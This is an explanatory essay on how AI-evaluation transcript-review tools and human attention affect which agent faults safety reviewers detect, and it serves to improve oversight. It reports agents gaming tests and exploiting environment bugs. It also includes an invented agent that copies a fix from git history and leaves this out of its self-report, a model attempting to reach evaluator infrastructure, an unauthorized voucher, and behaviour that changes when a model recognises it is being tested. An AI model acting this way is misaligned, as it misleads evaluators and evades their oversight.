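# How transcript review interfaces affect what AI safety evaluators notice and report

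## What transcript review involves and where the interface makes choices

Transcript review means reading the records of tests run on AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Evaluators give agents tasks to find out what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intended. A run is one attempt at a task, a transcript is the full record of a run, and a reviewer is a person who reads transcripts to judge how the model behaved. Reviewers almost never read everything. Software searches, ranks, summarises and displays the transcripts, so a seemingly cosmetic choice, such as whether a results list shows the agent's closing message or its commands, may determine whether anyone notices a fault.

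Few experiments have compared such designs on working safety evaluators. Most of what evaluators have published about transcript review is advice from their own practice. One example is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other groups. The guide acknowledges that much of its advice rests on informal experiments and anecdote.

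### What a transcript contains and who reads it

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the structure of a typical agent run. A system message describes the agent's role, and a user message gives the task. The model then produces a message with up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary, and a tool call, which is an instruction to run a command. The tool's output comes back as the next message, and the loop repeats until the agent submits a correct answer or uses up its budget. Most evaluators also store metadata such as the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) it used, and the score.

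Any of these parts can be sparse or missing. One model in the AISI study wrote no commentary in more than three quarters of its messages. In AISI's later study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it determines at each step how much to reason. The reviewer of such a run has to rely on commands and outputs, and an interface that puts reasoning first will have little to display there.

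The transcript also differs from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's closing account of its work, called its self-report, is the least reliable part of the transcript for a reviewer to read alone.

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers all read transcripts. Anthropic has built its own viewing tools, and its staff do not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an academic comparison of agents, used a language-model judge on 1,634 transcripts. The institutes also share methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*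 describes its contributions to the joint guide and to a shared review tool.

Reviewers need software because there is too much text to read in full. The AISI study of cybersecurity tasks covered nine models, 71 tasks and ten attempts at each, for a total of 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many exceeded 10,000 words. If all of them ran to 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about two working years to read them. Reading a random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If 10 out of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, somebody who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no faulty ones.

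Evaluators therefore use scanners, which are automatic checks that search transcripts for a stated pattern, either by keyword or with a second language model. A rubric is the written definition that a scanner or a person applies. A flag is the mark a scanner puts on a transcript or passage so that a person will look at it. Inspect Scout and Docent, two tools that evaluators use, both run scanners.

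### Why a pass rate is not enough

Evaluators usually publish a pass rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which the agent succeeded. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that two agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions. A pass rate can also misstate an agent's capability by a wide margin.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded them. METR regards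 none of these as a robust measurement. The three estimates use the same runs and differ only in how they treat those attempts, which evaluators cannot identify from a pass rate.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other problems and made the software around the model less restrictive, the model scored 95%.

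*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether an agent's success would survive a small change of environment, even if finding a shortcut shows a kind of ability. Success that came from copying a bug fix out of a project's history would not survive, since a new bug has no fix on file. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. This is compatible with checking transcripts for shortcuts, because the advice is about automatic graders, which cannot easily tell an unexpected route from an illegitimate one, while a person reading the transcript sometimes can.

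### A fault that looks like ordinary work

The transcript below is invented, though CAISI has described a real agent searching a project's history in a similar way. The task is to repair a date-handling library that rejects 29 February. The bug report is dated 3 March. The project uses git, which stores every past version of the code with a short description of each change, called a commit.

| Step | Agent's comment | Action | Result |
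|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll reproduce the bug first. | Runs the date tests | 1 failed, 41 passed |
| 2 | The check is probably in the parser. | Opens `parse.py` | 180 lines of code |
| 3 | Let me look at this file's history for context. | `git log --all --oneline -- parse.py` | 23 commits, one titled "Accept 29 February in leap years" |
| 4 | (none) | `git show` on that commit | A nine-line change, dated 9 June |
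| 5 | Now I'll correct the month-length check. | Edits nine lines of `parse.py` | File saved |
| 6 | Running the tests again. | Runs the date tests | 42 passed |
| 7 | The parser used a fixed length for February. I corrected it and all tests pass. | Submits | Pass |

The agent opens the answer at step 4 and copies it at step 5. Neither step looks odd, because programmers consult a file's history every day, the commands do no damage, and the comment at step 3 gives an ordinary motive. Every sentence of the self-report is true, but it omits where the nine lines came from. To see the fault, a reviewer has to notice that the commit was made three months after the bug report and that the agent's edit matches it line for line. This is easy in seven rows, but in a transcript of 400 messages the dates may be hundreds of messages apart.

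Subtle misalignment is behaviour like this, which departs from what the developer or user intended but looks routine in the transcript. It is also a silent fault, because no failed check or warning reveals it.

The test setup in the example was faulty because the evaluators left later commits in the copy of the project they gave the agent. The agent's use of those commits may also be a fault of the model, depending on the instructions. When CAISI reviewed its own evaluations, it found that some prompts had never told models not to look up published solutions. A reviewer who sees step 4 without the task's rules beside it cannot tell whether the agent broke them.

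Reviewers look for both kinds because each can be mistaken for the other. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench Airline and found errors or ambiguities in 25. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means that faulty tasks caused much of the agents' apparent unreliability. The AISI study of cybersecurity runs found the opposite case. About 30% of one model's transcripts were some 800 messages long. Their length suggested that the model had worked hard and failed, but 95% of its messages in them were refusals.

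Sometimes a transcript shows both a fault in the test environment and concerning conduct by the model. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that nobody could solve it. The model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. A review form that allowed only one cause would have recorded either AISI's mistake or the model's attempted intrusion, but not both. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with environment faults first in capability tests, because they distort everything measured afterwards.

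### Four stages between a fault and a published finding

For a fault to reach a published finding, software must first surface the transcript, which means putting it somewhere the reviewer will see it listed. The reviewer must open it, recognise the behaviour as faulty, and report it. Some faults drop out at each stage. The chance that a given fault ends in a report is the product of four conditional chances:

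P(report | fault) = P(surfaced | fault) × P(opened | surfaced) × P(recognised | opened) × P(reported | recognised)

where the last three chances also refer to faulty transcripts only. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are faulty and the chances are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Stage | Chance | Faulty runs remaining, from 10 | Interface functions at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | 0.6 | 6 | Search and ranking |
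| Opened | 0.5 | 3 | Snippets and summaries |
| Recognised | 0.4 | 1.2 | Highlights, comparison views, layout |
| Reported | 0.8 | 0.96 | Labelling forms |

The product is 0.096, so ten faults yield about one report, even though none of the four chances looks disastrous by itself. Perfect reporting would raise the expected number of reports only from 0.96 to 1.2, while perfect recognition would raise it to 2.4. This is a reason to find out where a given review loses the most faults before redesigning anything.

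This breakdown is an accounting device with invented numbers, not a fitted model. The stages also interact. A misleading summary can discourage a reviewer from opening a transcript, and affect how they read it if they do. Reviewers also go back, and someone who recognises one copied fix will probably search for others, so ten similar faults tend to be found together or not at all.

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, an Australian study, multiplies the chances that a sick person sees a doctor, that the doctor takes a sample, that the laboratory identifies the pathogen and that the result reaches the health authorities. The researchers expected severe cases to pass the early steps more often. If glaring faults also pass each stage of a review more often, published findings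 will over-represent them, and subtle faults will seem rarer than they are.

Opening and recognising need separate entries because people miss things they have looked at. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the reader's gaze never landed on the nodule. In 25% it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and in the other 45% for longer. These shares come from X-ray films, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for text. The four-stage account also puts some failures to look under recognition, such as when a reviewer opens the date-library transcript but never scrolls as far as step 4. This is why layout and highlights share that row. CAISI had its scanners return message numbers so that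 human reviewers could go straight to the relevant passage.

### Measuring what a review catches

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain the fault, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Suppose a scanner flags 30 transcripts, 6 of which are faulty. Its recall, the share of all faulty transcripts that it flags, is 6 in 10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are faulty, is 6 in 30, or 20%. Precision is this low because prevalence is low, even though the scanner wrongly flags only 24 of the 990 sound transcripts, about 2.4%. A scanner that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well a scanner finds faults either.

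Precision is easy to measure because people read the flagged transcripts. Measuring recall also requires checking the unflagged ones. Dubois and colleagues tell evaluators to sample those too, but with 4 faulty transcripts among 970, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 65% of the time.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the purpose. For rare, serious acts such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators focus on avoiding misses, since people can discard a few false alarms by hand. CAISI likewise began with deliberately "overzealous" scanners. But looser scanners give reviewers more to read. If a scanner flags 30 transcripts and catches 6 of 10 faulty ones, a reviewer with time to open 15 flagged transcripts at random will find 3 faulty ones on average. If a looser scanner flags 90 and catches 9 of the 10, the same reviewer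 will find only 1.5 on average. The reviewer finds half as many despite the higher recall, unless the ranking puts the real faults near the top.

Flags also change how people read. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition, which separates omission errors (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it) from commission errors (acting on a machine's wrong advice). Suppose a reviewer recognises 4 of 10 faulty transcripts when reading unaided, but only 2 when each is labelled "no issues found", so the label has caused two omission errors. If the same reviewer confirms 3 false alarms because the scanner's explanation sounded plausible, those are commission errors.

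The effect can be large in other fields. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but when the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alert system. Prescribing is a shorter and more structured task than reading an agent's run, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but transcript reviewers are exposed to the same risk. In the example above, the four faulty transcripts that the scanner missed reach a reviewer without a flag, if they reach one at all.

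## What the current review tools put in front of the reader

Reviewers see an unflagged transcript only if the review software lets them come across it, and Inspect Scout and Docent handle this differently. AISI built Scout with the software developer Meridian Labs and publishes it as open source. Transluce, an AI research lab, released Docent in March 2025 and has since changed the workflow it recommends.

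This section relies on documentation and the developers' own case studies, which show what each tool offers and how it behaves by default. None of this evidence comes from watching reviewers at work, so it cannot show what they notice. Developers also tend to publish cases in which their tool found something.

| | Inspect Scout, March 2026 | Docent, March 2025 | Docent, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
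| What appears first | Results of past scans | A summary beside each transcript | An analysis plan: queries, prompts and tables of results |
| What takes a click | A scan's results and the transcripts behind them | The passage behind a summary or search result | The transcript behind a row in a table |
| What a language model wrote | Answers and explanations from model-based scanners | Summaries, search results and clusters | The plan itself and the judgements in it |
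| How to reach unflagged transcripts | Open the transcripts directly | Browse the transcripts and their summaries | Open the "no match" rows; ask for a new query to see runs the plan left out |

### Inspect Scout starts from scan results

According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* as of March 2026, the viewer opens the folder of saved scan results by default. It lists scans from newest to oldest. A reviewer who keeps the defaults therefore starts with a scanner's conclusions, ordered by when each scan ran rather than by how serious its findings are.

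To use a model-based scanner, the evaluator writes a question, such as whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from completing its task. A language model answers the question for each transcript and can include an explanation and references to the messages it relied on. The reviewer can look up those messages, but the explanation already gives the reviewer an interpretation of them.

The parts of a transcript that a scanner reads matter as much as the question it is given. Meridian Labs' sample keyword scanner searches only the agent's own messages for "password", "secret" and "token". In the date-library example in the previous section, the date of the copied commit appears only in a tool's output, so a scanner limited to the agent's messages could not find it. The function that turns messages into text for a language model also omits system messages by default. If the evaluators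 put their ban on looking up published solutions in the system message, the model judging the run will not see the rule that the agent broke.

A missing flag can also mean that the scan of that transcript failed. By default, Scout records the error and continues scanning the other transcripts. The evaluator can then retry the failed transcripts or mark the scan as complete without them. Anyone who reads the results later has to check for errors before treating an unflagged transcript as clean.

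AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives three examples of ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs that the model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. None of them would catch the copied date fix. Someone would have to suspect that kind of shortcut and write a scanner for it before Scout could flag it.

### How a keyword scanner missed refusals

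Dubois and colleagues work through an example in Scout that shows how much a flag can depend on wording. They wanted to measure a model's ability on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway through.

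To roughly estimate how common this was, they wrote a scanner that searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases. When they checked its results by hand, they saw that models worded refusals in many ways, especially across model generations, and that some transcripts contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

They then built a language-model scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. It read whole transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. On 400 validation transcripts, it chose the same category as the researcher 99% of the time. While reviewing those results, the team noticed that some models gave up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the environment. Despite the scanner's close agreement with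 the researcher, the definition of indirect refusal had not covered this behaviour, so the team widened it.

The guide does not report how many refusals the keyword scanner missed, so the scanner's recall is unknown. The team also knew from the low scores that something was wrong and which transcripts to read. But an agent that copies a bug fix gets a passing score, so a reviewer who opens transcripts only after a surprising failure has no reason to read that run.

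### Choosing which transcripts to read by hand

The guide divides transcript analysis into seven steps: defining its purpose, organising the transcripts in a database, exploring them, refining the research question, developing a scanner, validating it, and using the results. Manual reading is part of the third step, exploring the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip this step.

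One suggested approach is to draw some transcripts at random and choose others by their metadata. A reviewer might take transcripts of different lengths, some that passed and some that failed, and some from tasks where repeated attempts scored very differently. Runs that came close to the message limit are worth opening because they may point to a badly designed task or a broken tool. Reviewers should also oversample rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations.

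Two of the suggestions are especially useful for finding silent faults. One is to read successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. The other is to read runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reviewers can follow both suggestions without knowing in advance what the shortcut looks like, which is an advantage over a scanner written for one behaviour.

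The guide also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This would miss the copying in the date-library example, which happens in the middle of the run. The guide's suggestion to read about five turns on either side of a moment of interest would work well there, but only once something had pointed the reader to the right moment.

Sampling by score or length is practical only if the tool makes it easy to filter on those fields. The examples in Scout's documentation filter with a line of Python or a setting in a configuration file. That suits the person who built the evaluation better than a colleague who only opens the viewer.

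### What Docent's searches turned up

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool at its release. Docent used a language model to summarize each transcript, including the agent's key steps and any moments where it made a mistake, did something unexpected or made important progress. Clicking on a block of the summary opened the matching passage. Users could also type a question, such as whether the agent had done anything irrelevant to the task, and Docent would search all the transcripts and cluster the matches.

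Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the summaries often contained false positives. A reader can catch these by opening the passage, but omissions are harder to catch because there is no block to click for what the summary left out.

The searches did find real problems. On InterCode, a set of hacking exercises at roughly high-school level, the team asked Docent to cluster the reasons why GPT-4o got stuck. Many involved missing tools. After the team installed these and enabled network access, the share of successful attempts rose from 68.6% to 78%. Of the 11 tasks that the model had still never solved, four were broken, including one whose answer key rejected the correct answer. The team found those four manually, not with an automatic search.

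Docent also found behaviour that looks reasonable in isolation. In τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark, a search found two runs in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher that the airline's policy did not allow. In one of them, Claude offered the voucher as a condolence because the customer's wife had died. A reviewer without the policy in view would probably have read this as good service.

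A case from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful tasks, shows how a flaw in the test environment can change the behaviour under test. Meng and colleagues searched the benchmark for runs in which the agent tried to open files that did not exist, since the task definition might be faulty. In one such run, the error message included a file path beginning `benchmark/harmful_tools/`, which revealed to the agent, Claude, that it was in a test involving harmful tools. Claude then refused the user's request to plagiarise a short story. When the team edited the transcript so that the path began with `tools/` and resumed the run from there, Claude did not refuse.

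A benchmark that counts refusals would have recorded the original run as good behaviour, even though the agent may have been reacting to a folder name. The published account covers one such edit, so it does not show how much the paths distorted AgentHarm scores overall. But agents seem to recognise the test in other runs too. Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, a product page, reports that agents in AgentHarm frequently suggest that they are in an evaluation.

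The search was for missing files, but the more important discovery came from reading the error message. The summary "the agent could not find the file" would have been accurate but would have left out that discovery. This supports showing tool outputs word for word next to any summary of them, though a single case cannot show how often it would help.

### From searches to analysis plans

Until 2026, Docent's users ran the searches themselves. They filtered the runs, for example to failed ones, wrote a rubric, looked at the matches and clustered them. Transluce advised people who did not know exactly what they were looking for to start with a general rubric, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing the first results. As of November 2026, Transluce says on its instructions page that it no longer recommends search and clustering as a primary workflow and keeps the instructions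 only for people with saved searches.

Transluce's online overview in May 2026 still listed search and clustering, but it also described a built-in agent that would look for failure modes and return a report. In June, Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) set out the current approach, in which the reviewer puts a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, and the agent writes a script called an analysis plan.

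A plan contains two main types of step. Query steps select, filter and group runs by their stored fields. Reading steps pass the selected material to a language model, called the judge, along with a prompt that may contain a rubric. The judge typically reads one run at a time, and a later step can gather all its answers and prompt a language model to cluster them. The plan appears on a web page that shows the reviewer each query, prompt and table of results.

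Transluce made the change because coding agents speed up this kind of analysis but make subtle mistakes. They may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and these mistakes aren't apparent in the final output. Without a plan, a reviewer would have to find the important choices in hundreds of lines of logs. The plan puts these choices on one page, and another person can rerun the script. This is clearly better than an agent-written report for checking how someone reached a conclusion.

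The drawback is that the reviewer makes fewer of the choices. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, as of August 2026, describes the web page as read-only. The reviewer cannot sort or filter the tables that query steps produce on the page, and has to ask the coding agent to rewrite the query to put the most suspicious runs at the top. Each row links to its transcript only if the query includes an ID column. The reviewer can require approval before each reading step runs, but an account setting can approve every step automatically, in which case the judge may finish before anyone has read the rubric.

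The plan also determines what the judge receives, which by default is the full messages without metadata. If the date of the bug report in the date-library example existed only in the metadata, the judge could not determine that the copied commit came later. The reviewer can ask to include the metadata, but they have to realise that it matters.

Transluce's own demonstration shows how the first query limits what a reviewer can find. To look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software changes from GitHub, Claude Code wrote a plan to select 200 runs scored as successful and have a judge rate each one for suspicious behaviour. The work took about 15 minutes and found instances of cheating. Starting with successful runs is sensible because cheating in those runs inflates the score. But this selection leaves out runs in which an agent tried to cheat and failed, which matter to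 an evaluator studying the model's conduct as well as its score.

Successful runs beyond the 200 are missing too, and a rare fault could easily be among them. The plan shows the limit of 200, so a careful reviewer can raise it. Someone who goes straight to the table of results will see 200 rows, including those the judge rated as innocent, with no sign in the rows that other runs were left out.

Transluce investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its plan used a query to find the tasks on which one model did worse, and a judge then compared a failed run with a successful one on the same task. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to confirm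 them.

A comparison like this has to consider time limits as one explanation, since a slower model can run out of time on tasks it is able to solve. Terminal-Bench treats time-outs as a source of measurement noise, and version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. With a shorter limit, a judge that read only the messages might attribute a timed-out run's failure to the agent's strategy, especially if the time-out appeared only in the metadata.

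Transluce's descriptions of Docent reflect the same shift. In May 2026 Transluce presented it as a set of tools that "helps users form hypotheses about their agents". A month later, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* said that Docent itself analyses the transcripts and explains which failures or environment problems are driving the results. Language models did the searching in both versions, but users of the older one chose the runs and wrote the rubric, and had a reason to look at early matches to improve the rubric. A reviewer who approves a finished plan can skip that reading. This might make them less likely to come across something they had not asked about, but no one has tested this.

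### Graph views

Scout and Docent both present a transcript as a sequence of messages. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns a transcript into a graph showing which actions produced each piece of data and which later actions used it. A reviewer starts from a table showing how often each run used each tool, along with details such as score and cost. They can then open the graph of a single run, or a joined graph that merges similar actions from several runs and displays rare branches separately.

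A graph like this could help reviewers notice faults whose evidence lies far apart in the transcript. In the date-library example, it might link the copied commit to the agent's edit, depending on how the software recovers links. AgentTrails creates a firm link when a later command mentions an identifier from an earlier result, such as a file name or web address. It treats shared content as weaker evidence, which a language model helps to assess. Nine copied lines of code would count as weaker evidence.

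The joined graph has a drawback for this purpose. In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues rank runs of a gene-analysis task by score and find that the best one used fewer tool calls than several others. They treat its direct path as the model to follow and the extra branches in lower-scoring runs as candidates for pruning. This may well be right for scientific workflows, but a run that copies its answer is also short and high-scoring, the combination that Dubois and colleagues tell reviewers to be suspicious of. If most runs copied the answer, the joined graph would show copying as the normal path and the honest attempts as extra branches.

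Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on two scientific tasks but did not test it with users. They marked the correct links by hand in ten transcripts (234 links in all) and describe the early results as promising. They have not yet assessed how well the graphs work for very long transcripts or large collections, where a safety evaluator would need them most.

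## What information foraging and sensemaking theory predict

Information foraging theory makes predictions about how long reviewers will read before moving on and which transcripts they will skip. The documentation for a review tool shows what reviewers can open, but not what they will do. The theory treats people looking for information much as biologists treat animals looking for food. Sensemaking theory, which is related, deals with how people organise what they find and how that affects what they look for next.

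Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center developed most of information foraging and sensemaking theory from the 1990s onwards, by studying office workers, web users and intelligence analysts. Others later applied it to programmers. None of these studies observed AI safety evaluators. The theory can suggest which interface effects to look for, but the effect sizes calculated below are based on invented numbers.

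### When to leave a transcript

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, start from the observation that information, like food, comes in clusters, which they call patches. For a reviewer, each transcript is a patch. A forager spends some time moving between patches and some time inside them, and the rate of gain is

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

where G is the total value of what the forager finds. Moving between transcripts takes longer than loading a page, because the reviewer also has to choose the next transcript and learn the rules of its task. Value is harder to define than calories. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a Canadian defence report that proposes the theory as a framework for intelligence analysis, notes that it depends on the searcher's task. Here it will simply be the number of faults found.

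Let g(t) be the expected gain from reading one transcript for t minutes. The average rate is then g(t) / (T_between + t). It peaks where its derivative is zero, which gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (T_between + t)

The left side is what one more minute in this transcript would yield. The right side is the reviewer's average yield per minute, including time spent moving between transcripts. The reviewer should therefore leave when the next minute would yield less than the average. Biologists call this rule the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976.

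Suppose the chance of spotting a fault within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/5). The chance is then 18% after one minute, 63% after five and 86% after ten. If moving to the next transcript takes five minutes, the rule becomes e^(t/5) = 2 + t/5, and the best reading time is about 5.7 minutes. The table also includes two possible improvements to the software.

| Situation | Best reading time | Chance of spotting the fault | Finds per minute |
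|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes to reach the next transcript | 5.7 minutes | 68% | 0.064 |
| One minute to reach the next transcript | 2.9 minutes | 44% | 0.113 |
| Five minutes to reach it, but faults take half as long to spot | 3.8 minutes | 78% | 0.089 |

Faster navigation and a display that makes faults quicker to spot both raise the number of faults found per minute and shorten the time spent in each transcript. But faster navigation lowers the chance of catching any particular fault, while the better display raises it. The figures for faults found per minute apply when every transcript contains a fault. If only one in a hundred does, they are a hundred times lower, but the best reading times stay the same because prevalence multiplies both sides of the rule.

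When there are always more transcripts to read, faster navigation lets reviewers find more faults in the same time. With a fixed batch, the outcome depends on what reviewers do with the time they save. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to read 100 faulty transcripts. If moving between transcripts takes five minutes, the best plan covers 56 transcripts and finds about 38 faults. If it takes one minute, a reviewer who follows the rate-maximising rule finishes the batch in under six and a half hours and finds 44. A reviewer who uses the whole ten hours can read each transcript for five minutes and find 63. An evaluator who installs faster navigation for a fixed batch should therefore ask reviewers to spend longer on each transcript than they would under the rate-maximising rule.

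Reviewers are more likely to miss faults that appear only late in a run. Suppose a fault appears after four minutes of reading, and the chance of spotting it follows the same curve from then on. A reviewer who stays for 5.7 minutes has a 29% chance of spotting it, while one who leaves after 2.9 minutes has no chance. The first four minutes act like extra travel time, so a reviewer who knew about them would stay for 9.7 minutes even if navigation took only one minute. But reviewers don't know in advance which transcripts have late faults, so those who set their pace for early faults will systematically miss late ones.

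Real readers also judge a text by how it begins. Bryant describes research by Duggan and Payne on skim reading, in which people read a section until the flow of information dropped below some threshold, then skipped to the next. This works only if some sections are more useful than others and the start of each one indicates how useful the rest is. The date-library transcript fails the second condition because it opens with an agent running tests.

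### Information scent and the transcripts nobody opens

A reader has to guess what an item contains before opening it. In information foraging theory, the cues for this guess are called information scent, and they include a link's label or the few lines under a search result. Researchers often estimate scent from words, treating a label's scent as strong if its words tend to occur alongside the words of the searcher's goal.

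Stuart Card and colleagues logged people's clicks and keystrokes as they searched the web for information, and analysed four participants in detail. According to Bryant, participants backtracked more when looking for a particular set of film posters than when looking for the date of a comedy show, possibly because the poster task had poorer cues. A computer model based on scent later predicted which links the participants chose and when they left a site. They tended to leave once the remaining links looked unlikely to help. This is useful evidence that people follow cues, but it comes from very few people, who knew what they were looking for.

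Scent determines what a reader opens, and the theory's diet model describes how selective the reader should be. Bryant repeats an example in which a trader earns $10 from each emailed order and saves 10 cents, on average, from each piece of junk mail. Every message takes a minute to read. She should read the junk mail if orders arrive every four hours, but if they arrive every hour she should ignore all of it, however much there is, because she earns more per minute from orders alone.

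Unflagged transcripts are like the junk mail. In the first section's example, a scanner flagged 30 transcripts, of which 6 were faulty, and missed 4 faulty ones among the other 970. With the spotting curve above and five minutes between transcripts, a reviewer finds about 0.013 faulty transcripts per minute by reading flagged ones. Reading unflagged ones yields at most 0.0008 per minute, even if opening them takes no time. To find as many as possible, a reviewer should therefore read all the flagged transcripts before opening any unflagged ones, even though 40% of the faulty transcripts are unflagged.

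If the reviewer is trying to estimate how common the fault is, a clean unflagged transcript is also valuable, because it is evidence about recall. What evaluators ask reviewers to produce may therefore affect their reading as much as the software does.

Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) conclude in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* that if new technology speeds up the delivery of good and bad periodicals equally, an analyst should reject more of the bad ones instead of reading everything. A tool that makes every transcript easier to reach could likewise make reviewers quicker to dismiss those that look dull.

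### Evidence from programmers who debug

Debugging resembles transcript review more closely than web search does, because programmers search through a large body of technical text for something wrong. In *How programmers debug, revisited*, Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013) observed ten professional programmers as they debugged a real open-source program. The programmers talked about following cues far more often than about hypotheses. The researchers' model, which used scent to predict where a programmer would go next, did better than comparable models that ignored scent.

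In *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*, nine professional developers spent half their debugging time foraging. They also did more enrichment than the researchers expected, meaning that they changed their environment to make it more rewarding, for example by running a narrower search to get more relevant results. Reviewers who can filter and reorder transcripts themselves might do the same, which is a reason to be wary of read-only tables.

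These results support using scent to predict where reviewers will look. They are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers will notice a silent fault. Someone who is debugging already knows the program misbehaves and can usually rerun it to check a suspected cause, but the date-library run contains no sign that there is anything to find.

### The cost of changing categories

After finding a passage, a reviewer has to decide how to classify it and whether it fits the existing categories. Russell and colleagues call this sensemaking, which means searching for a representation, such as a table or a set of categories, and putting data into it.

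Russell and colleagues' main case was a Xerox team that designed a training course on laser printers. The team filled in structured forms to describe 21 printers, each documented in 10 to 20 manuals and other papers. The first form had no place for many of the differences that mattered. A later version was ambiguous, so two people could reasonably have described the same printer differently. The team went through four versions. Russell and colleagues use the term "residue" for data that fit a representation, such as these forms, badly or not at all. Residue prompts people to change the representation and fill it in again, and the cycle repeats.

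"The Cost Structure of Sensemaking" divides the work of sensemaking into finding a representation, finding the data and entering the data into the representation. In the printer project, extracting and encoding data took more than 75% of the total time. The encoded data made automatic clustering possible, and the team could then compare two to three times as many properties as before. On a short project, the encoding would not have been worthwhile. Similarly, a reviewer with one afternoon may do better to read transcripts by hand than to build and validate a scanner.

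A rubric is a representation in this sense. The behaviour that led Dubois and colleagues to widen their definition of indirect refusal was residue, and they found it because people were reading transcripts to validate the scanner. If a language model fills in the whole table and people read only the table, a run that fits no category may appear as "no match", and nobody has a reason to revise the rubric. The theory is thus an argument for letting reviewers record "something else is odd here" and for making it easy to rerun a scan with a changed rubric. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to long agent runs and argues that asking for a summary helps mainly when readers know what they want to retrieve.

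### How early hypotheses narrow the search

*The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* (Pirolli and Card, 2005) describes the work of intelligence analysts as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search, filter, read and extract. In the sensemaking loop, they build an explanation and revise it to fit the evidence. While foraging, analysts fill what Pirolli and Card call a "shoebox", which *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (Adams and Hosking, 2021) explains is where they store material they may later use as evidence.

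New material can suggest a hypothesis, and a hypothesis sends the analyst back to look for more material. An early guess can narrow the search because it determines the next query and therefore what enters the shoebox. In the AISI study of cybersecurity runs, a reviewer who assumed the very long transcripts were determined but failed attempts might have searched next for technical obstacles. That search could have returned many plausible examples without revealing that most of the messages were refusals.

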